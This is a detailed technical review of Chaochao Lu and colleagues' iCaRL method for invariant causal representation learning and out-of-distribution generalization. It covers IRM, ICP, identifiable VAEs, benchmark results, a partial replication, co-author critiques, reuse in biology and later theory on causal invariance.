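# Chaochao Lu's work on invariant causal representation learning and out-of-distribution generalization

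## The problem of changing data and the causal answers available by 2020

Chaochao Lu is a machine learning researcher who earned a doctorate at the University of Cambridge through a joint programme with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Lu's supervisors included José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Bernhard Schölkopf. By April 2025 Lu was Lead of Safe AI at the Shanghai AI Lab, according to SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. Lu wrote three successive versions of the same work with Yuhuai Wu and these two supervisors: a draft called *Invariant Causal Representation Learning*; Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*; and a conference paper, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their method, iCaRL, builds predictors that keep working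 when the data change.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the stock example of a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture, and most of the camel photographs show desert. The network reaches a low error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard training procedure, does nothing to avoid such correlations, because it picks the predictor with the lowest average error on the pooled training data, where the background is informative.

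Pooling also discards information about which correlations change between data sources. An environment, written E, is one source or condition of data collection with its own probability distribution, such as photographs from a single country. If 80% of the cows stand in pasture in one environment and 90% in another, the link between cows and pasture is visibly unstable, while the shape of a cow stays much the same. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means predicting well in environments whose distribution differs from those seen in training. Arjovsky and colleagues measure it by a predictor's largest error over all possible environments, only a few of which appear in the training set.

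### Predicting from causes and from effects

The causal approach starts from an assumption about what stays fixed, which Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) state for one cause and one effect in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism that turns the cause into the effect, the conditional distribution P(effect | cause), carries no information about P(cause), so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example of gene splicing, genomic sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be stable over evolution, so a model of that machinery may also apply to other species.

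The direction of prediction therefore matters. When the inputs cause the target, a shift in the inputs should not change P(target | input). Much of machine learning instead predicts causes from effects. A digit recognizer, for example, infers which digit a person intended to write from the image that the intention produced. In that case, P(target | input) changes whenever the mix of digits changes. Schölkopf and colleagues, who call this anticausal prediction, recommend modelling P(input | target) first and then inverting it with Bayes' rule.

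Schölkopf and colleagues also used the assumption to predict when semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the labelled examples, should work. If the inputs cause the target, better knowledge of P(input) cannot improve the estimate of P(target | input), so the extra inputs should not help. In anticausal problems they may. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against results that other groups had already published. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven regression datasets that they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156, the smallest two-sided value their test can give for seven datasets). They found no significant gain in the nine that they judged causal (p = 0.65). These results fit the prediction, but the support is thin because they sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and their two collections of classification datasets held only one and three causal cases.

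If the target causes every input, a method that predicts only from causes has no inputs it can use.

### A three-variable model and invariant causal prediction

A small model that Lu and colleagues adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what predicting from causes can buy. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ₁(E))
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ₂(E))
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, σ₃(E))

The environment changes only the amount of noise. Lu and colleagues call the σs standard deviations, but their regression formulas are correct only if the σs are variances. If they are variances, a least-squares regression of Y on X₁ and X₂ gives X₁ the weight σ₃/(σ₂ + σ₃) and X₂ the weight σ₂/(σ₂ + σ₃). In effect, X₁ and X₂ are two noisy readings of Y, and the less noisy one gets more weight. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, the weights are as follows.

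| σ₃ | Both: weight on X₁ | Both: weight on X₂ | X₂ alone | X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

Only the causal predictor, which regresses on X₁ alone, has the same weight in every environment. When σ₃ = 0.2 in training, its mean squared error is 1, compared with about 0.17 for the two-variable predictor, so ERM selects the two-variable predictor. In an environment where σ₃ = 100, the error of that predictor rises to about 69.5, while the causal predictor's error is still 1.

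Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reversed this reasoning in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If regression on the direct causes is invariant, then invariance is evidence about which variables are direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), tests every subset of the observed variables to see whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and error distribution in all environments. It returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

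The guarantee has a short proof. When each subset is tested at level α, the true set of direct causes, Pa(Y), passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, it contains every variable common to all passing subsets. ICP returns only those common variables, so with probability at least 1 − α its output includes no false causes.

ICP may return no causes, as in the table's three environments, where the distribution of Y stays the same and the empty set therefore passes the test. If σ₁ also varies, ICP returns only X₁. Peters and colleagues also have to assume that there are no interventions on the target, Y. If σ₂ changes between environments, the spread of the errors in predicting Y from X₁ changes too, and even the true cause fails the test, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues thought ICP unsuited to this example. ICP is also hard to compute with many variables, since the number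 of subsets doubles with each added variable and exceeds a billion at thirty.

The problem is harder for images because we observe only the pixels O, which mix X₁ and X₂, rather than the two variables themselves. Every pixel may depend on both the animal and the background. Lu and colleagues point out that in that case no subset of pixels isolates the cause.

### Invariant risk minimization and its critics

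Arjovsky and colleagues kept the idea of invariance and gave up the search over subsets. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw observation into features, together with a classifier w that acts on those features. Write Rᵉ for the average error in environment e. The objective is:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

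This is a two-level optimization, because each constraint contains its own minimization. The constraint rules out features such as background colour, for which the best classifier differs between environments. Minimizing the sum of errors rules out a constant representation, which is invariant but predicts almost nothing. Since the exact problem is very hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation, IRMv1. IRMv1 fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty equal to the squared gradient of the error with respect to that multiplier. The penalty is positive if rescaling the output would reduce the error in some environment.

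The main guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues, Theorem 9, concerns the linear case. The target is a linear function of hidden causal variables plus independent noise with mean zero, the observation is a linear mixture of causal and non-causal variables, and both representation and classifier are linear. Let d be the dimension of the observation and r the rank of the representation. Given more than d − r + d/r training environments that differ enough from one another (a condition they call linear general position), a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. Each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, until only the invariant ones remain. Unlike ICP, the theorem allows mixed observations and non-Gaussian data, but with d = 100 and r = 10 it requires more than 100 environments. Two environments were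 enough in many of their experiments, but they wrote that they had failed to find and prove a nonlinear counterpart to the theorem.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, pointed out that Theorem 9 does not connect the rank of Φ to the objective that IRM minimizes, so it does not guarantee anything about the solution IRM returns. They analysed a model in which a label generates two groups of Gaussian features. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean of the environmental features shifts. In the linear case, even with unlimited data from each environment, the best solution to the IRM problem is the right one only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer, some combination of the shifting features has the same optimal classifier in every training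 environment. Using this combination satisfies the constraint exactly and lowers the error, so it gives a better value of the IRM objective.

Their nonlinear result is more negative. They constructed a representation that returns only the invariant features near the training data and all features elsewhere. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training points, and its penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM solution on almost every point, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough. They proved that such a solution exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training will find it. Still, the objective cannot rule it out, so a nonlinear guarantee would need some further assumption about how the data arise.

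Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRM restricted to linear classifiers, the form that IRMv1 approximates, can do worse than ordinary training (ERM) on a problem with only two binary inputs. The problem is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, the test on which Arjovsky and colleagues had shown IRMv1 working, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training but is misleading at test time. The "digit" bit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The "colour" bit disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, and 90% at test. The exact IRM problem gives a predictor with a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for linear IRM, so linear IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. Extra training environments do not help if colour disagrees with the label less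 than 28% of the time in each of them. The linear constraint requires only that rescaling the predictor's output would not improve it, and predictors that are not invariant can meet that requirement.

When they trained actual networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, not worse, and it still clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST settings, so the failure depends on the settings used. Two further results apply to exact IRM as well. First, a problem may have several invariant predictors, and the one with the lowest training loss can have a higher worst-case loss than another. Second, sampling noise in finite data almost always breaks exact invariance. In one example, shifts of at most 0.005 in the disagreement rates left linear IRM with a predictor that always outputs zero.

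### Recovering hidden variables

If one could recover X₁ and X₂ from the pixels, the causal question would again concern separate variables. The variational autoencoder (VAE), from a different line of research, seems suited to this mixing problem. It has two neural networks, an encoder that infers latent variables X from an observation O and a decoder that generates O from X. The prior distribution over X is fixed.

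An ordinary VAE, however, does not recover the true latent variables. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. The usual prior is a Gaussian that rotation leaves unchanged. If the latent variables are rotated and the decoder first undoes the rotation, the model generates exactly the same data, but each latent variable is now a blend of the old ones. The two models cannot be distinguished by any amount of data, even though one of them mixes cause and effect. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any prior that does not depend on a further observed variable.

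Their remedy, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), adds such a variable, U, which could be a class label or a time index. The prior becomes p(X | U), and they require it to be factorized, meaning that the latent variables are independent of one another once U is known. As U changes, the cloud stretches by different amounts along its axes. Rotating a stretched cloud tilts it, which makes the latent variables dependent and violates this requirement.

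Formally, U must take at least nk + 1 distinct values with sufficiently varied effects on the prior, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of statistics that describe each one. Ten Gaussian variables with changing mean and variance therefore require 21 values of U. The decoder must also be injective, meaning that different latent values never produce the same noise-free observation. Under these and some smoothness conditions, enough data determine the latent variables except for their order and a separate transformation of each. In simulations with five latent variables, iVAE's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true values, while an ordinary VAE and two related models failed to recover them.

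The theorem also leaves the ambiguity unresolved when the components are Gaussian and only their means change, because the clouds stay round. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim for discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

The factorized prior is a more serious restriction for causal purposes. It suits the three-variable model, where X₁ and X₂ are independent given Y and E, but not a target with two causes. If Y is roughly the sum of its two causes, Y and one cause nearly determine the other, so conditioning on Y makes the causes dependent. iVAE also does not show which of the recovered variables cause Y.

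For prediction, Lu and colleagues found that existing methods guaranteed generalization to unseen environments only when the representation and classifier were both linear, or when the task was to select among observed features. A game-theoretic variant of IRM allowed nonlinear models, but its theory covered invariance only across the training environments. Nonlinear representations with nonlinear classifiers, which image recognition needs, had no OOD guarantee. Lu and colleagues set out to provide one with iCaRL, which works in three phases. The first recovers the latent variables, the second searches for the direct causes among them, and the third trains a predictor on those causes alone.

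## What the experiments showed and how others received the method

Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL in 2021 and 2022 on artificial data, two sets of artificially coloured images and a collection of photographs. iCaRL did best on the images. Its results on the artificial regression data are harder to explain.

### Coloured images and photographs

In Colored MNIST, a classifier sorts handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most about 75% accuracy. The colour matches the noisy label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% at test. A classifier that used only colour would therefore score about 85% in training and 10% at test. ERM scored 84.88% in training and 10.45% at test, so it had learned little except colour. Colored Fashion MNIST is built the same way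 from pictures of clothing and footwear.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.45 ± 0.66 | 22.46 ± 0.68 |
| IRM | 62.75 ± 9.59 | 55.25 ± 12.42 |
| IRM game, fixed representation | 59.91 ± 2.69 | 69.25 ± 5.82 |
| IRM game, learned representation | 49.06 ± 3.43 | 70.19 ± 1.47 |
| iCaRL | 68.75 ± 1.45 | 73.61 ± 0.63 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 71.36 ± 0.65 | 74.67 ± 0.48 |

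The greyscale row shows how well ordinary training does when the images have no misleading colour. iCaRL comes within three points of that result on the digits and about one point on the clothing, and its results vary much less between runs than IRM's. On the clothing, the next-best method is a game-theoretic variant of IRM, which scores 3.4 points lower than iCaRL.

Lu and colleagues took most of the competing methods' figures from the earlier paper on IRM games, whose settings they adopted, rather than rerunning those methods alongside iCaRL. They used only the original colour settings. Kamath and colleagues had shown that IRMv1's advantage over ERM disappears under other settings, and iCaRL's results do not show whether it would do better there.

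VLCS, the only photographic dataset in the 2021 paper, is a more realistic test. It contains 10,729 photographs in five classes, drawn from four older collections. Lu and colleagues followed the protocol of DomainBed, a standard benchmark for OOD generalization, which holds out each collection in turn for testing and averages the results. iCaRL reached 81.8% accuracy and ERM 77.4%. The best rival, DANN, which trains features to prevent a second network from predicting the source collection, reached 78.7%. All nine rivals fell between 76.7% and 78.7%, so iCaRL's lead of 3.1 points is large for this dataset.

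### Were the latent variables recovered?

Accuracy alone does not show that iCaRL works for the intended reason, so Lu and colleagues checked whether its first phase recovers the latent variables. This phase uses NF-iVAE, their extension of iVAE to a non-factorized prior, which allows the latent variables to depend on one another given Y and E. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches true and recovered variables one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then averages the correlations over the pairs. The MCC is close to 1 when the model recovers each variable separately and lower when it blends them.

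Lu and his colleagues generated data in which Y has two causes, the simplest case that breaks iVAE's assumption of a factorized prior. Each of four environments had 1,000 samples, and a random neural network turned the two latent variables into ten observed ones. NF-iVAE recovered the original two-dimensional pattern up to the order of the variables and a separate transformation of each, but an ordinary VAE, iVAE and ICE-BeeM (a related energy-based model) did not. NF-iVAE also had a clearly higher MCC than the VAE and iVAE.

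Nobody knows the true latent variables of Colored MNIST, so Lu and colleagues trained each model on it several times from different random starting points and measured the MCC between runs. NF-iVAE again scored highest. This version of the MCC measures consistency, so a model that made the same mistake in every run would also score well.

Generated images give more direct evidence. When Lu and colleagues changed a latent variable that iCaRL had labelled causal, the digit changed shape but kept its colour. When they changed one labelled non-causal, only the colour changed. The published examples cover two digits, 3 and 8, with one variable of each kind.

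### iCaRL's theory does not cover the image tests

Lu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough data determine NF-iVAE's latent variables except for their order and a separate transformation of each. This identifiability theorem requires at least k + 1 distinct combinations of target value and environment, where k is the total number of statistics that describe the latent variables. The coloured-image models have ten latent variables with two statistics each, so they need at least 21 combinations. The appendix to the 2021 paper also lists a neural network with 45 outputs, which captures dependence between the latent variables. These outputs raise k to 65, so the models need at least 66 combinations.

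Two labels and two training environments supply four combinations.

The proof requires k independent shifts in the prior. Four combinations of label and environment give at most three, which is enough for one latent variable with two statistics. With two labels, ten latent variables would require 11 training environments, or 33 with the neural network included. VLCS also has too few combinations, since 50 latent variables require at least 101 and its five classes in three training collections supply 15.

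The 2021 paper does not address this count in its main text or appendices. Lu and colleagues do remark that the environment variable is unnecessary if Y alone takes enough suitable values, which could help with a continuous target but not with two labels. In *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022) proved a closely related theorem for a factorized prior and stated explicitly that the number of labels times the number of training environments must exceed the number of statistics.

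The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so NF-iVAE may still have recovered the right variables from the images. But Lu and colleagues' guarantee that iCaRL's predictor generalizes optimally to unseen environments relies on the same theorem, so it does not apply to these tests either, and the evidence that iCaRL works on images is purely experimental.

### The synthetic regression

The regression test uses the three-variable model introduced earlier, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Lu and colleagues set σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0 in all environments. They set σ₃ to 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and to 100 in the test environment, and drew 1,000 samples from each. The predictor receives X₁ and X₂ themselves (identity), a random linear mixture of them (linear) or the output of a random neural network (nonlinear).

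| Test mean squared error | Identity | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 220.79 |
| IRM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 149.60 |
| IRM game, fixed representation | 1.03 | 1.08 | 196.59 |
| IRM game, learned representation | 1.07 | 1.05 | 170.46 |
| iCaRL | 1.00 | 1.01 | 28.16 |
| Always predicting 0 (calculated) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its settings. With σ₂ = 0, Y equals X₁, which has mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor that always outputs 0 therefore has an expected squared error of 1. The appendices mention no rescaling of Y that would change this.

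In the identity and linear cases, iCaRL did no better on the test data than predicting a constant, while ERM and IRM made almost no error. Lu and colleagues call iCaRL "comparable with ERM and IRM" in these cases, which the results do not support. They suggest that recovering the variables only up to a nonlinear transformation may turn an easy linear problem into a harder one. In the nonlinear case, no method in the table generalized. iCaRL's error was less than a fifth of IRM's and about an eighth of ERM's, but still 28 times that of the constant.

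Setting σ₂ = 0 also makes this a poor test of spurious correlation, because the least-squares weight on X₂ is then zero in every environment and ERM finds the causal predictor on its own. The nonlinear case is difficult mainly because it requires extrapolation. At test, X₂ is spread about 45 times as widely as in the noisier training environment if σ₃ is a standard deviation, and about six times as widely if it is a variance. A network trained on the narrow range has to undo the mixing far outside that range.

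It is less clear why iCaRL's error rises from 0.01 in training to 1.00 at test in the identity case. One possible reason is that the encoder receives Y in training, whereas at test iCaRL must search for latent values that reproduce the observation. If information about Y leaks through the encoder, the predictor can look accurate in training and fail at test. iCaRL's training accuracy on the coloured images stays below 75%, so there is no sign of this leakage there.

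Lu and colleagues also replaced NF-iVAE with an ordinary VAE in the nonlinear case. The training error barely changed (0.26 compared with 0.29), but the test error rose from 28.16 to 1,174.96, with a standard deviation of 1,385.81 across runs. With the ordinary VAE, the second phase, which searches for direct causes, usually selected either all the latent variables or none, because each variable mixed cause and effect. This is good evidence that a prior conditioned on Y and E matters, but the experiment did not test the non-factorized part of that prior. Lu and colleagues left that part out because there is no dependence for it to model when there is only one cause.

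### A partial replication

In *Non-factorised identifiable variational autoencoders for causal discovery and out-of-distribution generalisation*, Alexandru rebuilt NF-iVAE from the public iVAE code and ran it on the same three-variable model with the same noise settings. The first phase worked, with an MCC above 0.9.

In the second phase, Alexandru passed the recovered variables and Y to the Peter-Clark algorithm, a standard procedure that builds a causal graph from independence tests. The graphs differed between networks trained under identical conditions. Some contained edges pointing in both directions, and in one every variable caused every variable, including itself. Alexandru points out that iCaRL cannot generalize if it cannot find the parents of Y.

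Part of this failure probably comes from the test problem. Independence tests on the three variables cannot distinguish the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ from its reverse, because both imply the same independences. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add tests involving the environment, as well as other algorithms for finding causal direction, but Alexandru's graphs have no node for the environment. Setting σ₂ = 0 adds to the ambiguity by making Y equal to X₁. The data then cannot show which of them is the cause, and either one accounts for all of the other's association with X₂, so small errors in the recovered variables can decide which edges appear. The replication therefore shows that the second phase is fragile on this problem, but provides little evidence about problems in which the causes and the target are distinct.

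Alexandru also tried dSprites, a set of small images of a white shape that varies in kind, size, orientation and position. Alexandru planned to train on every image except those with the shape in the bottom-right corner, and test on those. Training did not converge, which Alexandru attributed to a probable implementation error. Even a correct implementation would not have been guaranteed to work, because Alexandru used the kind of shape as the extra observed variable. dSprites contains every combination of its factors, so knowing the shape gives no information about size, orientation or position.

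The kernel conditional independence test, which checks whether two variables are independent once others are known, was another obstacle, because its running time grows with the cube of the input size. iCaRL applies the test to every pair of latent variables, 45 pairs for the coloured images and 1,225 for VLCS. Running the tests in parallel reduces the total time, but not the time each test takes.

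Alexandru did not train the final predictor, and recommended comparing the whole method with others on DomainBed. Wang and colleagues compared their method with 20 baselines on that benchmark. They cited iCaRL as related work but did not include it among the baselines.

### A comparison by a co-author

The most detailed criticism came from people close to the project, in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023). Hernández-Lobato co-wrote both this paper and the iCaRL paper. Lu and colleagues had also thanked Wenlin Chen, the 2023 paper's lead author, for contributing to iCaRL's identifiability proof.

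Lu and colleagues fit NF-iVAE's flexible prior by score matching, which compares the slopes of log-densities and so avoids computing the constant that makes the total probability equal one. Chen and colleagues mainly object that score matching is difficult to optimize in practice. They attribute this to the amount of computation it requires and the tendency of variational training to leave parts of a model unused.

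Their alternative needs many related regression tasks. A network trained on all the tasks together recovers the latent variables up to a linear mixture. A second model, MTLCM, then undoes the mixture by learning which variables are causes and which are effects in each task. Its prior is simple enough for exact likelihood training. The table gives MCC as a percentage for some of their settings. On the superconductor data, where the true variables are unknown, MCC measures agreement between five runs.

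| Data | iVAE | iCaRL | iCaRL given the task | MTLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear mixing, 10 latents | 74.29 | 66.00 | 64.04 | 99.71 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear mixing, 20 latents | 77.42 | 63.29 | 70.26 | 97.94 |
| Superconductors, 5 latents | 32.87 | diverged | diverged | 98.90 |
| Superconductors, 10 latents | 33.21 | 32.23 | diverged | 96.93 |
| Superconductors, 80 latents | 45.52 | 32.19 | 42.26 | 48.94 |

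Both synthetic rows have four causes per task, and the second has 100 observed variables. MTLCM leads in both, as expected, because the synthetic data follow its assumptions. The comparison between iCaRL and iVAE is more informative because the target has several causes, the situation for which Lu and colleagues developed the non-factorized prior. Yet plain iVAE scored higher than iCaRL in all 18 synthetic settings, and it still led in 16 of them when both models also received the task index. With two latent variables, Lu and colleagues had found that iCaRL scored higher. The more general prior may therefore help in small problems, while in larger ones the added difficulty of training may outweigh its benefit, though a better training procedure could change that.

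Chen and colleagues also object that the encoder in iVAE and iCaRL needs the target value, which is unknown at test time. The encoder does need it, but iCaRL does not use the encoder at test time and must instead run a separate optimization for each new example. Chen and colleagues' experiments measured only how well each method recovered the latent variables, so they do not show how accurate iCaRL's predictions would have been in new environments.

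### Reuse in biology

Biologists adopted NF-iVAE without the rest of iCaRL. Aliee, Kapl and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity*, worked on single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. Laboratories introduce technical differences into these data, which a useful model must separate from real biological variation.

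They adopted the non-factorized prior and score matching for one group of latent variables, tied to biological information, and added a second group for technical differences. They then trained several models on 15,496 blood-forming cells of 21 types and tested them on two unseen datasets from other donors and sites. Their model labelled 65.3% of cells correctly, compared with 56.3% for iVAE and 50.7% for NF-iVAE. Both iVAE and NF-iVAE had scored about 81% in training.

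This is an unfavourable result on new environments, but the test appears to have used all of NF-iVAE's latent variables, without iCaRL's search for direct causes. Aliee and colleagues attribute the poor performance to spurious information that remains in those variables, which the search is meant to remove. They also question Lu and colleagues' assumption that the process turning latent variables into observations is the same in every environment. The search cannot correct for a failure of this assumption, and Aliee and colleagues found that technical noise still affected NF-iVAE's latent variables.

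Bagheri, Dehshiri and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Identification of Essential Exogenous Nodes for Causal Sufficiency in Brain Networks*, used NF-iVAE to find brain regions outside a given network that influence several regions within it, since leaving out such common causes produces false causal links. They analysed brain scans of 172 people watching films. They first used independence tests to list candidate regions, then fitted NF-iVAE to the network's activity, with the participant's identity as the extra observed variable. They kept the candidates whose measured activity correlated strongly with a recovered latent variable.

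NF-iVAE gave noticeably higher correlations than iVAE, unlike in Chen and Aliee's results. It identified regions of the dorsal attention network as common causes for the visual network, which agrees with earlier neuroscience. Conditioning on the participant also gives the model 172 distinct conditions, compared with four in Colored MNIST. However, nobody knows the true causal graph of these brain networks, so the higher correlations do not show that NF-iVAE found the right causes.

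## Later evidence on causal invariance and its bearing on AI safety

Later theory suggests that robust prediction does not, in principle, depend on finding the right latent variables, so doubts about whether iCaRL finds them may not matter for its predictions. Tests on real datasets raise another doubt, because predictors restricted to causes have often done worse in new environments than predictors that use every available feature.

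### Robust prediction without the causes

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, asked whether invariance alone can reveal latent causes. In their model, a function f of the latent variables X, plus noise, produces the target Y. An unknown injective function g turns X into the observations O. Interventions can set the latent variables to any values but do not act directly on Y. The best predictor is the one with the smallest worst-case squared error over all such interventions.

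If X were visible, f would be the only solution. Any other function differs from f at some point a, and under an intervention that sets X to a, its error is the unavoidable noise plus the square of that difference. When only O is visible, the same reasoning gives f(g⁻¹(O)) as the unique solution, which undoes the mixing and then applies the causal mechanism.

The combined function is unique, but its two parts are not. Take any invertible function Ψ, apply it to the latent variables, and undo it before predicting:

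f ∘ g⁻¹ = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹)

Predictors that use X and Ψ(X) can make the same predictions in every environment, even if Ψ blends all the latent variables together, so invariant predictions give no reason to prefer X to Ψ(X). Requiring f to be linear barely helps. If Y depends only on X₁, then X₁ must be a linear function of the new representation, but X₂ can still be almost any function of it.

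Bing and colleagues remark that this ambiguity does no harm if the only goal is robust prediction, which depends only on the combined function. Their theorem does not contradict iCaRL, which adds assumptions about how the prior over the latent variables changes with the target and the environment. Those changes rule out most choices of Ψ.

Recovering the latent variables might still help a learner find the right predictor from limited data, even though that predictor can be written without them. The optimum in Bing and colleagues' argument covers every possible intervention, but a learner sees only a handful of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues had shown that with so few, the IRM objective can favour a predictor that fails in other environments.

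Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, showed that latent variables can be recovered without causal assumptions. They derived 30 earlier identification results by requiring the representation to keep enough information about the observation and to respect a symmetry known to hold in the data. For example, two photographs of one object from different angles share the latent variables that describe the object. These variables can be isolated as a block without any intervention, though they may remain mixed with one another. In a synthetic test, they also found that methods designed for interventions need only a distribution that stays the same across datasets, whether or not a real intervention could have produced the data.

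Learning the causal graph, by contrast, often requires explicit causal assumptions such as interventions. In iCaRL, this requirement applies to the second phase, the search for direct causes, which is also where Alexandru's replication failed.

### Hard searches and incompatible invariances

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the problem ICP solves by searching every subset of variables is hard for any algorithm. They assumed that the exact covariances of all variables are known in two environments. Even then, deciding whether any non-empty set of variables predicts Y with the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact.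 The problem stays hard even when the data determine the causal solution uniquely.

This is a worst-case result for a search without further assumptions. iCaRL tests latent variables in pairs instead of searching all subsets, which requires stronger assumptions. Gu and colleagues offer an estimator that runs efficiently when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Adjusting one of its settings moves it gradually from ordinary pooled regression to the causal solution.

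They wanted that intermediate range because invariant predictors are conservative. Ignoring the background in the cow and camel photographs is wise if its link to the animal may reverse, but it discards useful information in any new environment where most cows still stand on grass.

Linear models, at least, may need fewer environments than iCaRL's theorem suggests. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, proved that the number need grow only logarithmically with the number of latent variables if each intervention fixes several of them at once. For every pair of variables, some environment must fix one and leave the other free, and another must do the reverse. Five environments are enough for ten latent variables if each variable is fixed in a different pair of environments. The method also needs an environment with no intervention and a change in the scale of the noise. Unlike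 most work on identifiability, the paper bounds the error from finite samples, but it assumes that the observations are an exact linear mixture, which is not true of images.

A more basic difficulty is knowing which invariance to ask for. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, compare three causal structures, each of which calls for a different condition on the representation:

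| Structure | What should be the same in every environment |
|---|---|
| The target causes the features | The representation's distribution, once the target is known |
| Features cause the target, and a hidden factor influences the features | The target's distribution, once the representation is known |
| Features cause the target, and a hidden factor influences the target and its effects | The representation's overall distribution |

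IRM and iCaRL are designed to meet the condition in the middle row. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information. For example, if sun exposure causes a disease and varies between hospitals, a representation with the same overall distribution at every hospital cannot include sun exposure.

Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, measures how badly a representation violates each condition and puts most weight on the one it violates least. On VLCS, the photographic benchmark that Lu and colleagues had used, SaCRL reached 78.7%, compared with 74.3% for ERM and 74.5% for IRM. Its lead over ERM matches iCaRL's 4.4 points, but the absolute scores are not comparable because Behnam and Wang trained only a small network on top of a frozen image model. They also chose the strength of the invariance penalty by accuracy on the test collection, which is impossible in deployment. ERM has no such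 penalty to tune, so part of the lead may come from this choice. In one test on another benchmark, PACS, they fine-tuned the whole network, and SaCRL, ERM and IRM scored within 0.2 points of one another.

In their Colored MNIST experiment, SaCRL scored 45.2%, above ERM's 27.2% but below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes. The dataset is also a poor test of incompatible invariances. Only the colour's relation to the label changes between environments, so a representation of shape alone meets all three conditions.

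### Causal predictors on real data

The strongest evidence against predicting from causes alone comes from tabular data. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to pick a set of features that almost certainly influence the target and a broader set that arguably do. They trained a range of models on each set and on all features, then tested them in new domains.

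Models using all features were more accurate than those restricted to causal or arguably causal features in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in new ones, and their accuracy fell no more between the two. In the diabetes task, education, past smoking and sex count as causes and hypertension counts as an effect; the domains are racial groups. Across the tasks that include effects of the target, adding them to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods did about as well as standard models restricted in this way.

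The causal sets were often tiny, with only five of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks, so they may have left out many real causes. The broader sets reduce this concern, since they had 1,445 features in those two tasks and still performed worse than using all features. Nastl and Hardt think their results are consistent with the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data and that supporters of causal methods should produce real benchmarks on which those methods succeed. iCaRL's result on VLCS is a candidate for such a benchmark, though it comes from the method's developers.

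Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the supposedly causal features were often unstable. They re-examined three tasks in which causal predictors had done especially badly and found that many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most. For many non-causal features, that relation barely changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors affected both the features and the target. In both cases, the experiment did not test a predictor built on a stable causal mechanism.

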